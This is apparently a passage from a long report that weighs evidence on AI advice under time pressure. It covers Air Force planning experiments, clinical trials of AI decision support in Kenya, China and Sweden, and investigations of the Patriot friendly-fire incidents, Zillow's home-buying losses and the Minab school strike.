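| | Time | Options | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
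| July, staff | About 16 minutes | 3 | No percentage published |
| July, software | About 8 seconds | 10 | On par with staff overall, 70% for one tool |
| September, staff | About 19 minutes | Fewer than the best software | 48% |
| September, best software | Under 1 minute | More than staff | 97% |

The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account identifies the judges, gives the number of plans or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The 97% is also for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for staff in general, so comparing the best tool with the best team would be fairer.

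Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress. The staff had one hour to work on problems outside their usual training, after reading about 20 pages of briefing documents, and used unclassified systems that differed from their own. The software received the same briefing, but the company with the 97% tool had first cleaned up all the data and rewritten the documents in a form its program could use. There may not be time for this preparation in a real attack.

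The stress is a fair part of the comparison because real crises also bring unfamiliar problems and short deadlines. A bigger limitation is that the 97% and 48% figures compare software alone with people alone. A commander would want to know how well staff plan with the software and how long they take to check and correct its plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some outputs as "80% solutions" that gave staff a starting point. Finishing them would take up some of the 18 minutes the software saved.

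Checking is hardest when software produces more options than anyone can read. In the July experiment, two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer keeping up with just one tool would have less than 0.6 seconds to review each solution. Staff would have to rely on the software to choose which options they see, so how well it chooses would matter as much as the share of options that are workable.

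The simulation also couldn't fully include weather. Organisers had to announce effects such as airfield closures manually, so the September test may have given the software few chances to repeat mistakes like the one in Claude's infrared example. Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps in making a plan. The Air Force planned three more DASH experiments for 2026, starting in May, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

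### Time, stakes and workload are different pressures

A short deadline seems to make people less accurate on their own and more dependent on AI. Hou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at the problem first, and evaluated the advice better when they had enough time after receiving it. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance.

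Unlike time pressure, higher stakes may lead people to deliberate longer, if they are allowed to, because they worry about making a mistake. Johnson's participants took longer and still followed more wrong advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff will catch an AI's errors because a decision is important, or that they will ignore its advice because they are in a hurry. It has to test the two pressures separately and then together, since an emergency usually involves both.

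Workload is the least studied of the three. None of these experiments varied the number of cases or simultaneous tasks while keeping the time per case the same. A nurse with eight patients has to divide their attention, unlike a pathologist with ten seconds to look at a single image. This difference could matter a great deal because, according to Rosbach and colleagues, most research on automation bias links the bias to multitasking. The September DASH experiment combined little time, unfamiliar problems and a lot of new information, so nobody can tell which of them reduced the staff's score most.

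Martinelli, Zhi and their colleagues tested language models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably give hurried users better advice, but the experiments can't show whether those users would notice the remaining errors.

### What a countdown leaves out

A ten-second countdown in an online experiment is artificial. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a time limit on each case. Pathologists can spend longer on a difficult image by hurrying through easy ones, or ask a colleague. Their use of AI might then depend on how well they can tell which cases are difficult.

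Acute stress involves more than a lack of time. According to research that Hou and colleagues cite, it can sharpen attention when people feel able to cope, and weaken memory and organisation when they feel overwhelmed. A pathologist who sees a timer beside an old research image is unlikely to feel overwhelmed, so the experiment may miss the conditions in which people most need help or are least able to judge that help.

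Emergency staff also work in teams, while most of these experiments measured people working alone at a screen. An ambulance crew has to share an understanding of the patient, the surroundings and what each member will do next. A paramedic who stops to read AI advice might miss a radio call, and a colleague who hasn't seen the advice might prepare for a different treatment. The team could then do worse even if the advice was correct and the paramedic was right to follow it.

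People who monitor an automated system for a long time can become slower to notice failures than people who do the task themselves, because their attention drifts. An experiment with 20 images is probably too short to show this, but a nurse may watch an AI's alerts through a 12-hour shift in which nearly all of them are unremarkable.

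## Randomised trials in working clinics and hospitals

Experiments with written cases measure people's answers, not what happens to patients. To find out whether AI advice makes patients healthier, researchers have to follow real patients treated with AI and compare them with similar patients treated without it, because individual success stories are weak evidence. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold until an AI alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard an unusual sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert probably helped the boy, but his case can't show how often such alerts help, how often they waste time, or how many such defects clinicians find without them.

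Comparing visits with and without AI can also mislead, because clinicians may turn to AI for difficult cases, which go badly more often anyway. Random assignment avoids this problem. In a working clinic or hospital, the result also depends on whether the clinician read the advice, the pharmacy had the drug and the patient took it. A randomised trial there is therefore the strongest evidence on whether advice changes outcomes, at least for the software, staff and patients it included.

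### Why researchers often randomise clinicians

Researchers testing a drug usually randomise patients. In a trial of AI advice, a clinician who sees an alert about one patient may remember it when treating the next. Patients assigned to care without AI would then benefit too, and the measured difference between the groups would shrink. Randomising clinicians instead avoids most of this problem, though colleagues can still share what they learn.

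A disadvantage of randomising clinicians instead of patients is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. If each clinician sees m patients and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ gives the equivalent number of independent patients. For a trial in Kenya, researchers planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a divisor of 1.5, so 9,000 patients would be equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones. Randomising 100 clinicians is also more likely to leave the groups unbalanced than randomising 9,000 patients.

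### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult, the background assistant that Njeri uses. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the study one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI can improve patient outcomes.

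The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda Health facilities to work with or without the assistant. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking critical concerns. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

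Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for facility and clinician, the odds ratio for failure with the assistant versus without it was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the assistant, but the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that the assistant reduced failures.

### How a higher failure rate can give a ratio below 1

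Without adjustment, the odds ratio is (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560), or about 1.08, which slightly favours working without the assistant. Adjustment can reverse the direction if the group with the assistant had more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, the assistant cuts the failure rate by a quarter at each of two clinics:

| | With the assistant | Without it |
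|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 48 failures in 1,600 patients (3%) | 16 in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 16 in 1,600 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 51 in 2,000 (2.6%) | 32 in 2,000 (1.6%) |

The overall failure rate is higher with the assistant only because most of its patients attended Clinic A.

The Kenyan groups were similarly unbalanced. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the assistant and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The imbalance probably explains much of the reversal, though differences between individual clinicians could also contribute. Comparing patients within the same clinic is fairer, so the adjusted ratio is the better estimate.

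Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but this is the adjusted estimate rather than a drop in the number of failures. The estimates for individual facilities favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each facility's estimate towards the average for all 16.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a drop to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients, by a standard calculation with similar assumptions. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

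Hospitalisations and deaths were rarer still, occurring in 14 patients with the assistant and 17 without it. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the assistant. By the 3/n rule, zero attributed events in 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000.

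### Better notes without clearly healthier patients

The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the assistant, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. Some of the improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care, because clinicians could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes. The assistant made no clear difference to whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or how they managed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

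An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians had the assistant. Physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits.

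The error rates help explain why fewer errors may not make patients noticeably healthier. According to the study's figures, the assistant prevented 7.2 treatment errors per 100 visits. If that was a 12.7% reduction, physicians must have found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the assistant. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the call still felt unwell, so most of these errors had no effect a patient would notice within a week. Some could still matter later, such as unnecessary antibiotics that encourage resistance.

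Patients' reports can make worse care look better. Patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

The earlier study may also have caused the later trial to understate the assistant's effect. The study ended on 18 April 2025, four days before the trial began in the same network. Among clinicians with the assistant, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes. If some of them then joined the trial's control group, they may have kept those habits.

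### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

The trial's reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4%.

Of the 716 decisions that the reviewers judged unjustified, at most 82 could have involved advice they didn't rate as safe, and at most 195 could have involved clinicians who followed the advice fully. In at least 439 of these decisions, therefore, clinicians underused the AI by ignoring or only partly following safe advice.

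Clinicians often underused the assistant's first version too, which they had to open by clicking a button. They did so in 46.8% of consultations between July and September 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found that clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of them. Clinicians acted on 22% of beneficial advice but 58% of harmful advice.

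That contrast may have arisen because the bad advice was easier to follow, not because clinicians preferred it. In the most serious cases, the researchers found that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. The review also had no comparison group, so it can't show what clinicians would have done without the model.

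Poor timing and poor fit with the clinic explain some of the underuse. Korom and colleagues found that when advice arrived as a patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and felt uncomfortable changing it. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Others complained that the assistant recommended drugs they couldn't get or raised too many alerts.

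Penda reduced underuse in the earlier study through coaching, colleagues who promoted the tool, and reports that showed clinicians how they ranked against each other. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. After the coaching began, the share fell to 20% with the assistant and stayed at 40% without it. Treatment errors fell by 12.7% during the coaching period, compared with 4.3% in the first month.

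Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts could also encourage automation bias, since a clinician can clear an alert by following wrong advice. People often followed planted errors in laboratory experiments, so a clinic that uses such rankings should also check how often its staff correctly reject alerts. The later trial added no incentives to use the assistant, so it is better evidence about ordinary use than about what intensive coaching could achieve.

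### A chatbot that interviews patients before the doctor does

Researchers can randomise patients if the AI runs before the consultation. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, did this with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Their chatbot, PreA, ran on an OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0 mini. It asked patients about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. One group used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third didn't use it.

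Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. The reduction was about 24% when the time doctors spent reading the reports beforehand was included. Help from staff made no significant difference, so most patients in the trial could apparently use the chatbot by themselves.

Doctors rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for their value in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the reports in the group without PreA. This difference is weak evidence of PreA's quality, because the comparison reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients who used PreA also found communication easier (3.99 against 3.44), but they knew which group they were in.

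Tao and colleagues wanted to know whether doctors simply copied the AI's conclusions. To make copying harder, they showed the reports on the patient's phone instead of the hospital computer. They then trained a program to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who hadn't. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct, was 0.57. Tossing a coin would score about the same, given the mix of notes.

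The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the AI's content. It is good evidence that doctors didn't paste in large amounts of text, but weaker evidence that the reports didn't sway their judgement. A doctor can accept a suggested diagnosis and describe it in their usual words, and 876 notes from 24 specialties may be too few for a program to detect this. If the reports had no effect on decisions, they also didn't improve them. The trial shows that PreA saved doctors' time, but it didn't measure health outcomes, so it can't show whether patients recovered as well after shorter consultations.

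### Breast screening in Sweden

The most convincing success comes from a much narrower tool. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

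The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

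| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial therefore only had to show that the new method was no worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this standard. The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be due to chance, although Lund University reported fewer missed cancers in its headline.

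The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Data on breast cancer deaths would be stronger evidence, but would take many more years to collect.

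### Why screening was easier to improve

Transpara does one task on one kind of X-ray, whereas AI Consult has to cover anything from a rash to chest pain, using whatever the clinician has typed. Screening also has a clear outcome, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer and two years of follow-up reveal most of the cancers that radiologists missed. In contrast, whether a patient with a cough gets better depends on much more than AI Consult's advice.

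How hospitals used the software probably mattered too. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the risk score determined how many did, so the saving in work didn't depend on changing anyone's mind. A clinic using AI Consult, by contrast, benefits only if a busy clinician stops and changes the plan.

Stable images also make it easier to judge a new version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version from the trial (1.7) with a newer one (2.1) on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). Such re-testing can show whether an update has made the software worse at the same task, but it can't replace a trial.

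### Defence and finance

It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable trial in defence or finance. The US Air Force's DASH experiments used simulated battles, and the live trading tests of language models had no human traders to randomise.

A bank could randomise which of its traders get AI advice, but luck would obscure the results, as it did in the short live trading tests. Let a be the percentage points that the advice adds to a trader's yearly return, and s the typical effect of luck on that return. With N traders in each group, luck typically moves the difference between the two averages by s × √(2/N). For a to be twice that size after one year, the trial needs N = 8 × (s/a)². If a = 1 and s = 10, each group needs 800 traders, or more if traders make similar bets. Traders who share ideas would also make the difference between the groups harder to measure, and a bank that found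 a real advantage would have good reason to keep it secret. Lending would be easier to study because a bank makes many separate loans and eventually learns which borrowers repay.

In war, a commander could hardly leave some units without a tool believed to protect them just to create a comparison group. Units also fight side by side against an enemy who reacts to them all, so one unit's use of AI can affect another's results. An army might randomise a tool in routine work such as maintenance or supply, but it would learn little from this about choosing targets.

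### Emergencies and overload

None of the three trials tested AI advice in emergencies. The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, partly because research assistants had to obtain written consent before the consultation. PreA's users were outpatients well enough to chat on a phone while they waited, and mammograms do not need to be read immediately.

The trials included busy staff. Njeri's team sees five or six patients an hour, and the Chinese specialists spent only a few minutes on each patient. But no trial randomly varied the workload, so the results can't show whether AI helps more or less when a clinic is overwhelmed. The Kenyan researchers found no sign that the assistant's effect depended on the time of day or day of the week, but with only 196 treatment failures in total, they could have missed a large difference.

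Heavy use can also slow the software down. When Penda first gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians, so many requests came in at once that the model took much longer to answer, which hadn't happened in testing before the launch. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice from a slower reasoning model might arrive too late to use.

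Newer models may give better advice at the same speed, but these trials can't show whether patients would benefit. The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and appeared in print almost a year later, when GPT-4o was several generations old. A better model would also do little if clinicians kept ignoring good advice.

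## Investigations of three failures: Patriot, Zillow and the Minab school strike

Unlike a trial, which follows decisions forward to their results, an investigation starts from a bad result and works backwards through records, wreckage and interviews. It is often the only source of evidence about conditions that would be unethical to create for an experiment, such as a war. It can also find causes that no test of the software would include, such as a missing radio or a database that nobody updated.

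An investigation can establish a chain of causes. Suppose a wrong entry gets onto a target list, a reviewer misses it and a commander approves the strike. A correct entry, a better review or a refusal would each have prevented the strike, so the wrong entry, the failed review and the approval are all causes, and blaming one doesn't excuse the others.

An investigation of a single failure can't establish a failure rate, because people rarely investigate decisions that went well or errors that did no visible harm. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the US military used its Maven targeting system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS. One of the sites hit that day was a primary school. We can't infer from that strike how many such errors the target list contained, or how many a slower process without Maven would have made. Investigators also know the outcome, so the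 warning signs look more obvious to them than they did to the people involved.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks an object. Its software then classifies the object by comparing its speed, height and flight path with stored criteria, and shows the crew the result. In automatic mode, the software can launch a missile unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents within eleven days.

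On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world instead of only the threats expected from Iraq. The Tornado also didn't answer the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had no wider picture of the aircraft nearby.

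The crew had about one minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. According to the board, Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person made the decision to fire, but the training discouraged waiting.

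In the second incident, a US F-16 pilot detected a radar locking on to the aircraft and fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Then, on 2 April, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the software had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Units had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without a separate order.

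In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for. In Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, all successfully or probably successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

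There were roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged. With a base rate that low, even very accurate software raises many false alarms relative to real ones. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be wrong. In a war with thousands of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same software would almost always be right. Patriot would have scored very well on a test against missiles alone in either case.

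John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, blamed unwarranted trust in the automation. He argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people who supervise such a system need more expertise than routine drills give them. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to have more control, but that wouldn't have been enough to save the Tornado. With one minute to decide, no link to headquarters and no reply from the aircraft, even a sceptical crew would have had little evidence to justify holding fire. The Board's other recommendations, to fix the identification equipment and let batteries share a picture of the airspace, addressed this lack of information.

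### Zillow's house purchases in 2021

In 2018, the US property website Zillow began buying homes to resell within months after light repairs. The business, Zillow Offers, relied on forecasts of what each home would sell for. Zillow already published an automated valuation called the Zestimate, which came from a statistical model trained on past sales, not a language model. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for eligible homes in some cities. Staff then inspected the home and settled on a final price.

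In 2021, Zillow put the Zestimate's median error at 6.9% for homes that weren't on the market. On a $300,000 home, that is about $20,700, a large error for a business that hoped to make a few per cent on each sale. Errors that cancel out in a test can also add up to a loss in purchases, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000, and Zillow offers $320,000 for one and $280,000 for the other. Its average error is zero, but only the first owner is likely to accept, so Zillow overpays by $20,000 for the home it buys. Zillow therefore needed to know the error on accepted offers, which a test on all homes doesn't measure.

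US house prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to the summer of 2021, the fastest rise on record, and then the growth slowed. In the spring, Zillow had sold homes for more than it forecast, but in the autumn it was selling them for less than forecast. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the return on each home had swung from a gain of 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

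Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. At about 105 purchases a day, an error that takes two months to show up in resale prices affects more than 6,000 homes by then. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million. For the full year, its home-buying division reported a loss of $881 million before tax.

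Barton blamed the market and the forecast, saying that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The Wall Street Journal reported another cause that month, citing people familiar with the business. Managers wanted to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor, so they ran a drive to buy houses faster, called Project Ketchup. They reportedly raised offers above the model's prices and discouraged the company's pricing analysts from questioning them. Shareholders who sued Zillow made similar allegations.

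If these accounts are right, managers overrode the model and made the losses larger. The model's offers had seemed too low while prices were soaring, so managers raised them shortly before the market cooled. The evidence for these overrides comes from unnamed employees and a lawsuit, whereas the company itself reported the purchases and losses.

Opendoor faced the same market in 2021 and reported no comparable write-down, which suggests that the slowdown alone didn't cause Zillow's losses. But Opendoor lost $928 million in a single quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates rose, so its pricing may have been better than Zillow's but still not good enough for a real downturn.

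### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bombs had begun falling on Tehran, and staff were phoning parents to collect their children early, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

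Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths. Iranian state media's count rose to 168 in the days after the strike, and a local prosecutor later revised it to 156.

The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which US forces were attacking that morning. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound, so a stray missile is unlikely to explain the strike. Someone seems to have targeted the building without knowing it was a school.

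The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but it has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, dates this concession to testimony or remarks by Admiral Brad Cooper, the regional commander, on 19 May. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that US forces targeted the building recklessly. This means that they aimed at the building without checking properly, a failure the mission called "beyond mere negligence", and not that the mission thought they knew it was a school.

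### An old record and a note nobody saw

The school building had once belonged to the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images show a wall appearing between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Anyone could have found the school on the internet, according to the Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

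At least one American analyst noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, retelling a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst flagged it in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets didn't know the building was a school. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the main point and fit the physical evidence.

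The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and US government auditors criticised the system in 2020. In this part of the chain, the problem was old software and too few connections between systems.

Old imagery only partly explains the Minab strike. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall was at least three years old by then. Newer images would have helped, but someone also needed to look at the existing ones and ask why a military building had its own wall and entrance.

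Several groups were supposed to catch such mistakes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the usual targeting steps. Intelligence staff compile possible targets and a separate no-strike list of places such as schools. Specialists match weapons to targets, lawyers advise on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for a commander to approve. These steps work as a series of safeguards only if the reviewers have different information.

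If each of four reviewers misses a wrong entry 10% of the time and they check independently, all four will miss it once in 10,000 cases. If they all consult the same database, the last three will probably repeat the first one's mistake, and the risk stays close to one in ten. When the database lists a school as a naval facility, a lawyer can carefully assess the strike on that basis and still approve the school's destruction.

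Target vetting, an optional procedure, checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone vetted this site.

### Fewer people to check

The work of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence included updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff heavily and the updating stopped. Another former official called the bombing a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

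Bryant also said that staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's note had gone unseen since 2019, so the cuts didn't create the error. They did remove people whose job was to find such errors, but nobody can say whether those people would have reached this building in time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

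The fast pace made the staff shortage worse. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 sites, enough to check a recent satellite image and search the internet, takes 500 hours. That is 25 hours each for a team of 20, or two and a half hours each for a team of 200. But the Minab base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years, so staff could have checked it long before the war, whereas the Patriot crew had only a minute. The organisation apparently didn't assign enough people or require a fresh check.

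### What Maven and Claude did

Maven is a software platform that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. According to CSIS, the US command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 sources of data in 2024. Maven labels objects in images, ranks the aircraft that could strike them, manages target lists and assesses the damage after a strike. Its labelling was reportedly much less accurate in snow. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets and reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

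Claude, Anthropic's language model, was an addition to this platform. Accounts of what it did differ:

- The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
- The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest.
- Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps other parts of Maven work together.
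- Albergotti describes it as a tool that scans and summarises documents.

The first version is probably a misattribution, because 1,000 is also the number of targets that CSIS credits to Maven as a whole. But suggesting a target differs little from identifying a point of interest if an officer then sees that point on a list. None of these accounts names the version of Claude or shows that it processed anything about the school. There is therefore no public evidence that Claude chose the school, or that it had nothing to do with the strike.

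### The March and September accounts

Investigators considered AI a possible cause from the start. The New York Times reported on 11 March that they were examining whether AI models or other data-processing software had led to the mistaken targeting. The press has since reported two explanations.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, speaking to Semafor | People involved in the military's internal review, speaking to Bloomberg |
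| Main error | Analysts missed the change to the site or didn't record it | Staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much |
| Maven's part | Little or none in choosing a fixed site that was already listed | It recommended the school site |
| What supports it | Satellite images and later reports of the analyst's note | No published documents |
| What it leaves open | Why nobody corrected the record before the strike | Where Maven's recommendation came from |

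In March, Albergotti's sources argued that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have exposed it. They were largely describing how the military normally selects such targets, not what was in the records for this one. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

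Another problem with the argument is that an AI system that could have caught the mistake is different from the one the military was using. According to Defense One, Maven already combines classified data with public information to find targets. If so, it could have used evidence like the school's website, and either nobody applied that function to this location or it failed.

Bloomberg's sources took part in the review, so their account is more informative about what happened inside the command. But they are unnamed, and nobody outside can check what they saw. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, also describes AI's role as unresolved.

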